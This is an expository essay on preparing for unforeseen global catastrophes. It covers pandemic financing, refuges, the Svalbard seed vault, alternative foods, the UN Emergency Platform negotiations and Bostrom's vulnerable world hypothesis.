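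A vaccine factory that has prepared for one virus can usually be adapted to another. The payout formula for the World Bank's bonds can't be changed once investors have bought them, though the cash released can pay for almost anything. In 2026 CEPI had laboratories and manufacturers ready but was short of money, while in 2019 the World Bank had money but could not release it. A reserve that paid for the first late-stage trials after any emergency declaration would supply the money without needing a list of eligible diseases, as long as governments funded it in advance.

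The World Bank now hosts the Pandemic Fund, which donors set up in 2022. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of votes on its board, which awards grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff, mostly before an outbreak. The earlier facility could not pay for preparedness, and it could not help a neighbouring country until the disease had crossed its border. The Pandemic Fund can also award grants faster when necessary, and in 2024 it gave about $129 million to ten African countries facing mpox. But its board still has to choose among applications, so it lacks the earlier facility's automatic payments, which were meant to protect poor countries from slow or political decisions.

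### How far a library of viruses reaches

A prototype helps only if the next pathogen resembles it closely enough. CEPI warns that some future pandemic viruses will probably be hard to vaccinate against, as HIV has been. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and know its family well, but they still have no vaccine, partly because the virus's surface changes so fast.

If a new virus came from a family not previously known to infect people, the library would have no prototype for it. The factories and trial networks would still be useful, but scientists would first have to work out which part of the virus to target. They could not expect to do that within the two days CEPI allows for adapting an existing design.

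The library does not cover bacteria or fungi, and the mRNA platform would not work against a mirror-image bacterium because human cells cannot make mirror proteins from mRNA instructions. Manufacturers would have to build the proteins chemically, and even then the immune system might barely respond to them. Masks and air filters should still work against the bacterium.

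## Refuges and emergency food

Some researchers who want to protect humanity from extinction look for fallbacks that would work even if the cause of a catastrophe were a complete surprise, much as an air filter can stop germs whatever disease they cause. They start from what a catastrophe might do, such as ruin harvests or spread disease. All-hazards planners reason similarly, but they usually count on help from places the disaster has missed.

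### Borrowing from engineers

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, applies this idea to extinction events that nobody has listed. He argues that decision theory cannot deal with them properly if it uses a fixed list of outcomes, because an event missing from the list gets no weight, as in a national risk register.

Engineers also face failures they haven't imagined. In a nuclear power station, these can come from human error, unexpectedly high loads or gaps in the theory behind the design. Engineers allow for such failures in two ways that don't depend on the cause. One is a safety factor, such as allowing only 50 tons on a bridge they calculate can carry 100. The other is a set of safety barriers, each strong enough to prevent disaster on its own. The barriers should be as different as possible, so that whatever breaks one is unlikely to break the next. Lifeboats are a barrier of this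 kind, because they save passengers whether the ship hits a rock or catches fire.

Humanity already has a safety factor, since it is numerous and lives on most of the planet's land. Jebari proposes adding a barrier, an underground refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40. A government would draft most of them by lot, like jurors, and replace them every year or so with newcomers who had spent several weeks in quarantine. The refuge would always be occupied, because people who fled there during an epidemic might bring the disease with them. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms, and the residents would have provisions for at least a few decades and tools and manuals for rebuilding industry.

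Jebari compares the cost of the refuge with that of an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would be far cheaper than a colony on the Moon, which he estimates would cost roughly $700 billion for 80 people. The comparison with a submarine is very rough, since submarines return to port for food.

He also suggests that a signal such as a steep fall in share prices might lock the doors for a time. That trigger doesn't depend on the cause of the catastrophe, but it could come late. In 2020, share prices didn't fall sharply until late February, several weeks after the WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19.

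### Sorting catastrophes by what they break

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by which critical systems they disrupt, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to stop it. A critical system is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper's examples range from the body's cells to the food supply.

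An asteroid impact, a very large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could each fill the upper atmosphere with dust or soot and block sunlight for years. A way to produce food without much sunlight would help after any of them, so a planner who weighs its cost against the chance of an asteroid impact alone will undervalue it.

Researchers can also use the classification to search for new dangers. They can pick a critical system and a way of spreading, check that no known danger spreads that way and harms that system, and ask whether anything could. Avin and colleagues hope to find some unknown risks this way, but they admit that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises. The list of critical systems also depends on what scientists know, so nobody could have included the ozone layer in 1850, before it was discovered.

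### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into prevention, response and resilience. A catastrophe causes extinction only if it gets past all three. The paper gives the probability of extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

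Suppose that over a century c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three makes it 1 in 2,000. Subtracting five percentage points, however, halves the risk if they come off c, lowers it by a quarter if they come off g, and removes it if they come off e.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their budget. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, once a large asteroid has hit, it is probably too late to stop the damage from becoming global, so governments would do more good by spending money on deflecting asteroids or securing food. For most dangers, the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers.

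This makes resilience attractive against unforeseen dangers. Nobody can estimate c or g for them, but halving e halves the risk whatever c and g are. It is hard to know, though, whether a particular refuge or food supply would halve e, because that depends on what the danger does.

One underlying cause can also weaken all three layers at once. Suppose governments are on good terms half the time and hostile the other half, and hostility makes every layer more likely to fail.

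| Relations between governments | Catastrophe starts (c) | It becomes global (g) | It causes extinction (e) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Hostile | 15% | 30% | 8% | 0.36% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.185% |

The true figure is almost twice the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three averages, and nearly all of it comes from the hostile periods. The formula still holds, because g and e are conditional probabilities. If a catastrophe has started, relations have a 75% chance of being hostile, so the right value for g is 25%, and by the same reasoning e is 7.4%. Separate agencies that each estimated the average strength of their own layer would miss this.

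Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors and suggest that reducing them may matter more than dividing money well among the layers. Their calculation omits interactions between the layers, but they describe a smaller disaster in which one event disabled a safeguard against another. An attack on one airport diverted so many planes to a second airport that pilots there could not use the separate taxiway, and two planes collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

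### The seed vault in use

In 2008, Norway opened the Svalbard Global Seed Vault inside a mountain on an Arctic island. Gene banks, which keep seeds of many crop varieties for breeders and researchers, can store duplicates there for free. The vault holds more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 gene banks, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

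Only one gene bank has needed its Svalbard duplicates on a large scale. Between 2008 and 2014, the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) sent about 116,500 samples to Svalbard, roughly 80% of its collection near Aleppo, Syria. The seeds in Aleppo survived the civil war in storage, but ICARDA could no longer grow fresh seed from them or send them to breeders. It therefore withdrew all of its duplicates in 2015, 2017 and 2019 and used them to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. The *Annual Progress Report 2025* from NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that handles the seeds in the vault, lists 116,507 withdrawn samples, all but 23 of them ICARDA's.

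The rescue worked well. Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* quotes the vault's coordinator saying that no samples were lost. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* reports that ICARDA had already returned fresh seed for 42,729 samples by the last withdrawal. These accounts come from organisations that run or fund the vault, but the new deposits are on public record. The shipments were also cheap. Crop Trust contributed just over $75,000 to them up to 2017, according to its *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault*.

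Zakaria Kehel, who leads ICARDA's gene bank operations, told Nature Middle East that the centre had not set out in 2008 to guard against political instability. The backup still worked because it was useful whatever the reason for losing the original collection. But civil war is a foreseeable danger, and other gene banks now use the vault with war in mind. In February 2025, it received 1,884 samples that Sudanese staff had rescued from their country's civil war. Sudan sent another 982 in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026), and Ukraine sent 773 that October.

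In 2016, after unusually warm and wet weather, water ran into the vault's entrance tunnel, which the designers had expected the frozen ground to keep dry. The water did not reach the seeds, but Norway then spent more on waterproofing the vault than it had on building it. NordGen also warns that the older seeds are ageing and that gene banks will have to replace them.

The vault preserves crop varieties rather than a supply of food. A sample usually contains about 500 seeds, which farmers would need sunlight and several seasons to multiply.

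### Islands

An island can isolate far more people than a bunker. In a 2020 article in *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island states by how well they could survive an extreme pandemic and help rebuild afterwards. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland were the top three. Boyd and Wilson later studied nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause, and judged that these three countries, along with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, could probably still feed themselves.

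The 1918 influenza pandemic provides evidence that isolation works. In November 1918, a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa kept the territory under strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. The quarantine worked before anyone knew the cause of the disease, since scientists did not isolate the human influenza virus until 1933. But the governor knew that a disease was travelling by ship, and closing the harbour would not have stopped a danger that reached the islands through the air.

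Modern islands also depend on trade. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its petrol and diesel. In a 2025 study, Boyd and Wilson estimated that crops grown inside the New Zealand city of Palmerston North could feed only about a fifth of its people if trade stopped. Farmers on nearby land could feed the rest, but they would need fuel for their machinery. The estimate would apply whether trade stopped because of a war, a pandemic or something nobody has thought of.

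### Food without much sunlight

The Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, and the following summer frost and rain ruined harvests in Europe and North America. Stored grain would have helped the people who went hungry, even though they did not know why the weather had changed. Scientists connected it with the volcano only about a century later.

A longer loss of sunlight would outlast the world's food stocks. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine. In their 2015 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood and edible bacteria that feed on natural gas.

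In a 2016 article, Denkenberger and Pearce put the chance of a 10% fall in world food production at about 1% a year and the expected deaths from such a fall at about 500 million. They calculated that planning and research for alternative foods would save lives for at most $400 each. Many of their inputs were guesses with wide margins of error, and both advocated the idea. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would roughly match what leading malaria charities spend to save a life.

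Later studies looked at how fast people could produce particular foods. In 2024, Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled seaweed farming after a nuclear war and found that farms in tropical seas could supply the equivalent of 45% of global food demand within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of this, because seaweed contains a lot of iodine, and the rest would become animal feed and fuel. Other researchers have estimated that factories could make enough protein for everyone from natural gas within about five years, at a few dollars per kilogram.

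That second estimate assumes a very large building programme. A plant in China that opened in 2023 can make about 20,000 tonnes of this product a year as fish feed, which contains roughly 14,000 tonnes of protein. At 50 grams of protein a day each, eight billion people would need about 146 million tonnes a year, the output of some 10,000 such plants. A war that darkened the sky might also destroy the factories, gas supplies and trade that the plan depends on.

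Farmers could also switch to varieties of their existing crops that ripen faster in cool weather. In 2025, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that world maize production would fall by 7% after a small nuclear war and by 80% after the largest one they considered. Switching to faster-ripening maize would raise production by about 10% compared with doing nothing. Farmers would need the right seed quickly, so Shi and colleagues suggested that governments prepare kits of suitable seed for each region in advance. Unlike the Svalbard vault, these kits would contain enough seed to plant fields.

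### Where refuges would help

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2014) concludes that refuges would make a difference in few catastrophes. Some catastrophes would also kill the people inside the refuge. For example, an intelligent enemy, such as a hostile AI system, could hunt them down. Others would leave enough survivors elsewhere to rebuild without a refuge's help. Still others, including severe climate change and nearby exploding stars, would damage the environment for so long that a refuge would not solve the problem.

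Beckstead also points out that many people already live or work in places that would serve as refuges. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and more than 100 peoples live largely out of contact with the rest of the world. He finds only two proposed catastrophes in which people in a refuge might plausibly be the only survivors. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and the other is a nuclear bomb designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. He doubts that either would kill everyone outside the refuges.

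Beckstead saw more promise in refuges after a famine or a social collapse, when scattered survivors might struggle to organise themselves. A refuge would already have skilled people, food and tools in one place. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more hopeful, arguing that refuges could help people survive many catastrophes and rebuild if they meet certain design criteria. The two articles may conflict less than they seem, because Beckstead mainly doubts whether a refuge would add much if people also survived elsewhere.

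Jebari proposes keeping the refuge's location secret to protect it from hostile outsiders. But with 150 new residents a year, about 1,500 people would have lived there within a decade, which would make the secret harder to keep.

A refuge is also an expensive way to save the lives of people alive today. At $2 billion, each of the 150 places costs about $13 million. If the chance that anyone will ever need the refuge is 1 in 1,000, the cost is about $13 billion per expected life saved. Jebari's case depends on the value of the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. People who give those generations little weight have good reason to prefer emergency food, which could save many more people alive today.

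Fallbacks might also weaken the will to prevent a catastrophe. Critics of American civil defence argued in the early 1980s that shelters would make leaders more willing to risk nuclear war. A refuge for 150 people offers leaders little comfort unless they expect a place in it. But suppose that a refuge halves e from 5% to 2.5%, while complacency raises c from 10% to 11% and g stays at 20%. The chance of extinction falls from 0.1% to 0.055%, but the chance of a global catastrophe that kills billions rises from 2% to 2.2%. Emergency food could make leaders more complacent, because it would protect whole populations, but it would also reduce deaths if a catastrophe came.

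### Dangers that nobody has conceived

Beckstead argues that because refuges would rarely help against the catastrophes people have described, they would probably rarely help against unforeseen ones too.

Mirror-image bacteria, which are not on Beckstead's list, offer a partial test of this argument. If such a bacterium spread through soil, water and air, it might reach isolated peoples, and submarine crews would be exposed when they returned to port. A sealed refuge with filtered air could keep its residents alive while supplies lasted, so it would offer protection that the existing refuges do not. But the residents could not safely leave while the bacterium remained outside, so the danger falls partly into Beckstead's category of lasting environmental damage.

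Fallbacks deal best with the first two of the three degrees of ignorance: a known danger of uncertain size, and a new danger of a familiar kind, such as an engineered germ. They can also work against the third, a danger that nobody has conceived of, as long as it harms people in a familiar way, such as by ruining harvests. If the harm itself is new, as ozone loss would have been in 1850, people are unlikely to have built the right fallback.

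## The United Nations Emergency Platform

In September 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Emergency Platform, a procedure for governments to agree on in advance that would set who calls an emergency meeting, who attends, and what the participants must promise. Agreeing only on a procedure requires less guessing about what kind of harm a catastrophe would do than building a refuge or an emergency food supply does. Member states discussed the proposal for three years and then agreed to little more than a study.

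### A procedure without an organisation

Guterres proposed the platform during the Covid-19 pandemic, in a report called *Our Common Agenda*. It would be "triggered automatically in crises of sufficient scale and magnitude", whatever their type, and would not be a permanent body. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and scientists. He also suggested regular exercises to test the arrangements.

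He gave more detail in March 2023, in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a policy brief for member states. By then he described the platform as a set of protocols that the UN would activate in a complex global shock. By this he meant an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's people and also causes secondary damage in several sectors. In his view there had been at least two since 2000: Covid-19, and the rise in living costs in 2022, which affected more than a billion people. He listed seven kinds that might follow:

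- large climatic or environmental disasters
- pandemics
- accidents or attacks involving a biological agent
- disruptions to the movement of goods, people or money
- destructive activity in cyberspace, or a loss of digital connections
- a major event in outer space that disrupts critical systems on Earth
- unforeseen risks, or "black swan" events

The definition does not mention causes, so the platform could have dealt with an unforeseen danger even without the last item on its list. The list only gave examples, and it dated quickly. It does not name artificial intelligence, but in September 2026 Guterres called runaway AI one of three existential threats, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

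The protocols did not exist yet. UN staff were to write them after the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, had approved the idea. States therefore had to decide on the procedure without seeing its details.

### Who would activate it

Guterres asked the General Assembly for a "standing authority" to convene the platform automatically. "Automatically" can only have meant without a new vote, because he also wrote that the Secretary-General would decide when to convene it. The Secretary-General would first have to consult the presidents of the General Assembly and, where appropriate, the Security Council, as well as the relevant governments, regional organisations and international agencies, but would not need their consent.

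The Secretary-General would consider how severe the crisis was, how many people, countries and sectors it affected, and whether an existing agency could handle it alone. Guterres set no minimum figure for any of these. The WHO's Director-General has similar discretion when he declares a health emergency.

The Secretary-General would activate the platform well after the WHO declared an emergency. When the WHO did so over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, laboratories had confirmed fewer than 10,000 cases. The outbreak was already an extraordinary event, but it had not yet severely disrupted the lives of a large share of humanity, as the platform's definition requires. By the second half of March, when governments around the world were closing borders and schools, it clearly had. A Secretary-General who followed the definition would have activated the platform about seven weeks after the WHO's declaration.

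Guterres mainly intended the platform for the wider consequences of a disaster, such as debt and hunger, for which a delay matters less. It would work poorly against a danger that governments have to stop early. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, but there was no disruptive event to respond to for the next eleven years. A mirror-image bacterium would not meet the definition until it had already spread.

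### What the participants would do

Participants would pledge money, technical help or policy changes and would have to accept accountability for keeping their pledges, but the United Nations brief proposes no penalty for breaking them. Most players in the Magdeburg experiments broke such pledges when the threshold was very uncertain. Participants in the platform would probably keep their pledges most reliably when experts could say how much was needed, which is hard early in an unfamiliar crisis.

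The platform would have no budget of its own. The UN would meet the first costs from existing resources, and its agencies would lend experts from a list drawn up in advance. The list would be a cheap way to prepare for unforeseen emergencies, since officials could include specialists in many kinds of shock and call on whichever ones they needed. The brief's recommendations to states omit the regular exercises proposed in 2021, although practice can reveal faults in a procedure before an emergency.

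Each platform would run for a limited period that depended on the type of shock. The Secretary-General could then extend it for as long as necessary and would report regularly to the General Assembly. Guterres's proposal set no maximum length and gave the Assembly no explicit power to end a platform.

### What states objected to

Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, reviews the debate for the Stimson Center, an American research organisation. Western and northern European governments were the most vocal supporters. The strongest critics were China and members of the G77, a large group of developing countries, though none seems to have rejected the idea completely.

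Some developing countries feared that a platform would let outsiders interfere in their affairs. Guterres had promised to respect each state's sovereignty, and a later draft added "national ownership and consent" as a guiding principle. The drafts did not specify whether this principle was a condition for activating a platform. If states had treated it as one, the country where a danger began could have blocked activation, much as a government can now delay reporting an outbreak.

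Others expected the platform to duplicate the work of existing agencies. Guterres replied that it would only bring leaders together and seek their support, and that the agencies would still run operations. But this meant the platform could do little about a danger for which no agency was responsible. Guterres had himself written that for some shocks the international machinery was "underdeveloped or non-existent".

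The hardest dispute was over who decides that a shock has occurred. Critics argued that a crisis would reach the threshold only if it hurt rich countries, and cited the debt crisis, which has hurt poor countries far more. The drafters responded with a sentence saying that global shocks harm the poorest most. That is true of many crises, but the sentence does not lower the threshold for a crisis confined to poor countries.

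Some participants in the debate wanted fixed numerical criteria, so that politics would not decide when to call a meeting. Guterres thought that such figures could mislead. His concern was reasonable for unforeseen dangers, because nobody knows which figures a new kind of harm will affect. But the UN could have used both methods. The Secretary-General would have had to call a meeting when one of a few general measures, such as deaths above the normal level, passed a set level, and could still have called one at other times. Since a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary meeting, these criteria could have been much looser than those of the World Bank's pandemic bonds, though leaders might stop attending after too many false alarms.

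Others argued that the Secretary-General needed no new authority. He can already call people together, and Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council. In April 2022, Guterres convened a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, and the General Assembly welcomed it only afterwards. They thought a formal procedure might slow him down.

### From standing authority to existing authorities

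States negotiated the proposal as part of the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement they adopted at a summit in September 2024. The table shows the wording in the drafts that Hoffman reproduces, followed by the adopted request from the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*.

| Text | What it asks for | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Standing authority for the Secretary-General to convene a platform "automatically" | |
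| Draft of 26 January 2024 | "Encourages" him to write protocols and convene a platform | Applies to shocks that affect several regions |
| Draft of 14 May | "Requests" him to convene "emergency platforms" and write protocols in consultation with states | A separate platform for each crisis |
| Draft of 17 July | Requests protocols, with criteria for starting and ending platforms | Adds national consent and protects the Security Council's role |
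| Draft of 27 August | Requests protocols "for the consideration of Member States" | An armed conflict is not by itself a global shock |
| Action 54(a), September 2024 | Requests him to "consider approaches" to a stronger UN response, "within existing authorities" | No mention of platforms, protocols or criteria |

The May draft was firmer than the January one, but in July the drafters stopped directly asking Guterres to convene anything. In August they also changed his role from coordinating the multilateral system to promoting its coordination. Hoffman thinks the August wording implied that the protocols already existed. The wording also gave states an opportunity to reject them. Shortly before the summit, he thought the softer language had eased governments' concerns, so he expected them to agree on some kind of coordinating mechanism, but they removed it.

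Under the final wording, the Secretary-General can still invite anyone to a meeting, but he did not get the Assembly's approval in advance. That approval would have made it harder for a government to dispute his right to act during a crisis. States also left out a request that UN agencies and international lenders cooperate with him and report to him on their part in the response. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund would still have answered to their own boards, but a request from almost every government in the world would have put some pressure on them.

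### What has happened since

The UN's tracking page for Action 54(a) lists two steps as completed. Officials set up an internal task team, due by the end of April 2025, and wrote a short paper, due by the end of June. The paper defines terms, maps existing mechanisms and explains how to involve member states. Officials planned to consult member states in the last quarter of 2025.

There is little sign of progress in 2026. In *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026*, a Stimson Center review published in June, Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues (2026) mention no consultations or protocols under Action 54. They judge progress by money instead, and rate the Pandemic Fund's growth from $547 million to $885 million in grants as substantive progress. That money helps countries prepare for disease, but it does not show whether governments have agreed how to respond together to other kinds of shock.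 The General Assembly met in July to take stock of the Pact. A summary of the meeting by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, covers finance, AI and outer space but not the response to global shocks.

The UN's finances have worsened. According to Ponzio and colleagues, members owed about $1.57 billion to its regular budget at the end of 2025, and the 2026 budget cuts about 2,900 posts. Funding for humanitarian emergencies fell from $37.13 billion in 2024 to $27.60 billion in 2025, about 61% of what the UN said was needed. States had removed the platform from the Pact before most of these cuts happened, so the cuts did not cause its failure. But Guterres had planned to run it with borrowed staff and existing money, and agencies that are losing staff will be less willing to lend those who remain.

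Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to revive the idea before heads of government review the Pact in 2028. Governments may find it easier to make narrower arrangements for dangers they have already identified, as the United States and China did in September 2026 when they agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

### A shock without a platform

The closest thing to a test of the platform came in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, soon fell by more than 90%. The strait normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, as well as natural gas and fertiliser. In April, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the crisis could push tens of millions of people into poverty, increase hunger and tip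 the world towards recession (UN News, *Hormuz crisis strangling global economy, Guterres warns, demanding solutions to end stalemate*, 2026).

That fits the 2023 definition well, and disruption to the movement of goods was on Guterres's list. The crisis therefore tested the UN's procedure rather than its foresight. The UN had no platform to activate, so Guterres announced a special task force on 27 March, about a month after the war began. The head of UNOPS, the UN's office for project services, led it, and its members came from the UN's trade and shipping bodies and the International Chamber of Commerce. UN News' *Middle East war* (2026) reports that the task force drew on earlier UN schemes for Yemen, Ukrainian grain exports and aid to Gaza.

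Guterres could evidently bring officials and business together without a standing authority, as the critics had said. A platform with staff already chosen might have started some weeks sooner and also involved the lenders, since a fertiliser shortage soon affects food prices and debt. But an earlier start would probably have changed little. According to The National's *UN chief proposes mechanism to protect fertiliser flow through Strait of Hormuz* (2026), in late August Guterres was still only proposing a temporary mechanism for fertiliser shipments, and Iran was still blockading the strait. The main obstacle was that the warring governments had not agreed to let the ships through, and a platform could not have forced them to.

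## Bostrom's case for standing powers against unknown inventions

Governments were unwilling to give the UN Secretary-General standing authority even to call an emergency meeting. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers far greater powers. He argues that some inventions, if made, would devastate civilisation unless states could already watch everyone within their borders and an international authority could overrule any state. Nobody knows whether such an invention is possible, and his argument doesn't depend on describing one.

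### The urn

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

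In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the United States had banned nuclear physics, scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. No government could have collected all the glass and batteries, and some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

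The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

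- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

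### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Bostrom's name for the example | Who causes the devastation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people who want to destroy | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states | Whichever side attacks first survives, so each fears waiting |
| Worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Emissions warm the planet by 15–20°C instead of about 3°C |
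| Surprising strangelets | People who mean no harm | A physics experiment turns the Earth into a different form of matter |

Physicists consider the last example extremely unlikely, but Bostrom points out that expert calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not react. It did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Nine years earlier, the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated that it would not set fire to the atmosphere, and they were right.

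Bostrom sorts the dangers by who causes the damage and why, so he doesn't need to know the technology. He argues that if an invention makes mass destruction easy, some people will want to use it, and states as they are now will fail to stop them all. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) makes a similar argument. He writes that free societies have more crime than police states, but that freedom has been worth the extra crime because individual criminals could not do much damage. He expects technology to change that, though he doesn't claim to know which technologies will come. Both writers describe what would follow from such an invention but give little evidence that anyone will make one.

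### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Bostrom does not estimate how likely a black ball is, but if each invention has a chance p of being one, the chance of drawing none in n inventions is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per invention (p) | No black ball in 100 inventions | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

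If every invention has the same chance p of being a black ball, the chance of survival falls towards zero as people keep inventing, however small p is. But if p starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves after every 100 inventions, civilisation has about an 82% chance of never drawing a black ball.

The formula also assumes that each draw is independent and that people learn nothing from earlier ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls and a 50% chance that p is 1 in 500. The average p is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of surviving 1,000 inventions is 57% instead of 37%. After surviving them, people could raise their confidence that the urn contains no black balls from 50% to 88%. Real history is less reassuring, because ploughs and looms could hardly have destroyed a civilisation, so their safety is weak evidence about engineered viruses.

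Inventions can also change how dangerous other inventions are. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, argues that the order of discovery therefore matters. A germ that could kill billions today might be a minor problem after someone invents a fast way to make vaccines, so the same ball could be black or grey depending on when somebody draws it.

### Why Bostrom settles on two remedies

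Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects stopping technological development altogether, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Governments could still discourage particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make nuclear bombs easier to build.

Changing people's motives would help most when only a few states have the dangerous technology, but would do little if mass destruction were easy. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who would use such a technology might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose that 8,000 people are willing to attack, and that causing devastation could require anywhere from one to 10,000 attackers, with the probability spread evenly across orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if devastation requires between 4,000 and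 8,000 of them, which has a probability of about 7.5%.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means stopping people before they act, including those whom no punishment would deter. To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output.

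Policing citizens would not stop states from attacking each other. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely while running the largest secret biological weapons programme of its time. For dangers that come from states, Bostrom looks to an institution strong enough to enforce agreements even when a state has powerful reasons to break them. It would also have to make every state police its own citizens, since one careless country could endanger the rest.

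Bostrom thinks the two powers together would protect against most vulnerabilities, but they help least against an accident that nobody expects. He defines such a vulnerability as one where even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. A world government with the same belief would go ahead too. It might employ better scientists or demand more tests, but its power over states would not help it find the mistake.

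### Acting before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to create these powers after somebody identifies a black ball. A global surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result only days after it is published. The superpowers also failed to eliminate nuclear weapons during decades when everyone acknowledged the danger.

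For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 officials and others involved in policy on artificial intelligence or biotechnology, mostly before or early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Several thought that governments would not create effective systems until after a disaster. The sample is small and not random, but the International Health Regulations fit this view, since governments finished revising them only after SARS.

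Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could use the system for repression. Possible safeguards include requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need.

### What he recommends and what he only examines

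Bostrom presents the freedom tags as an illustration, though many readers remember them as a proposal. He says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives governments an additional reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the objections.

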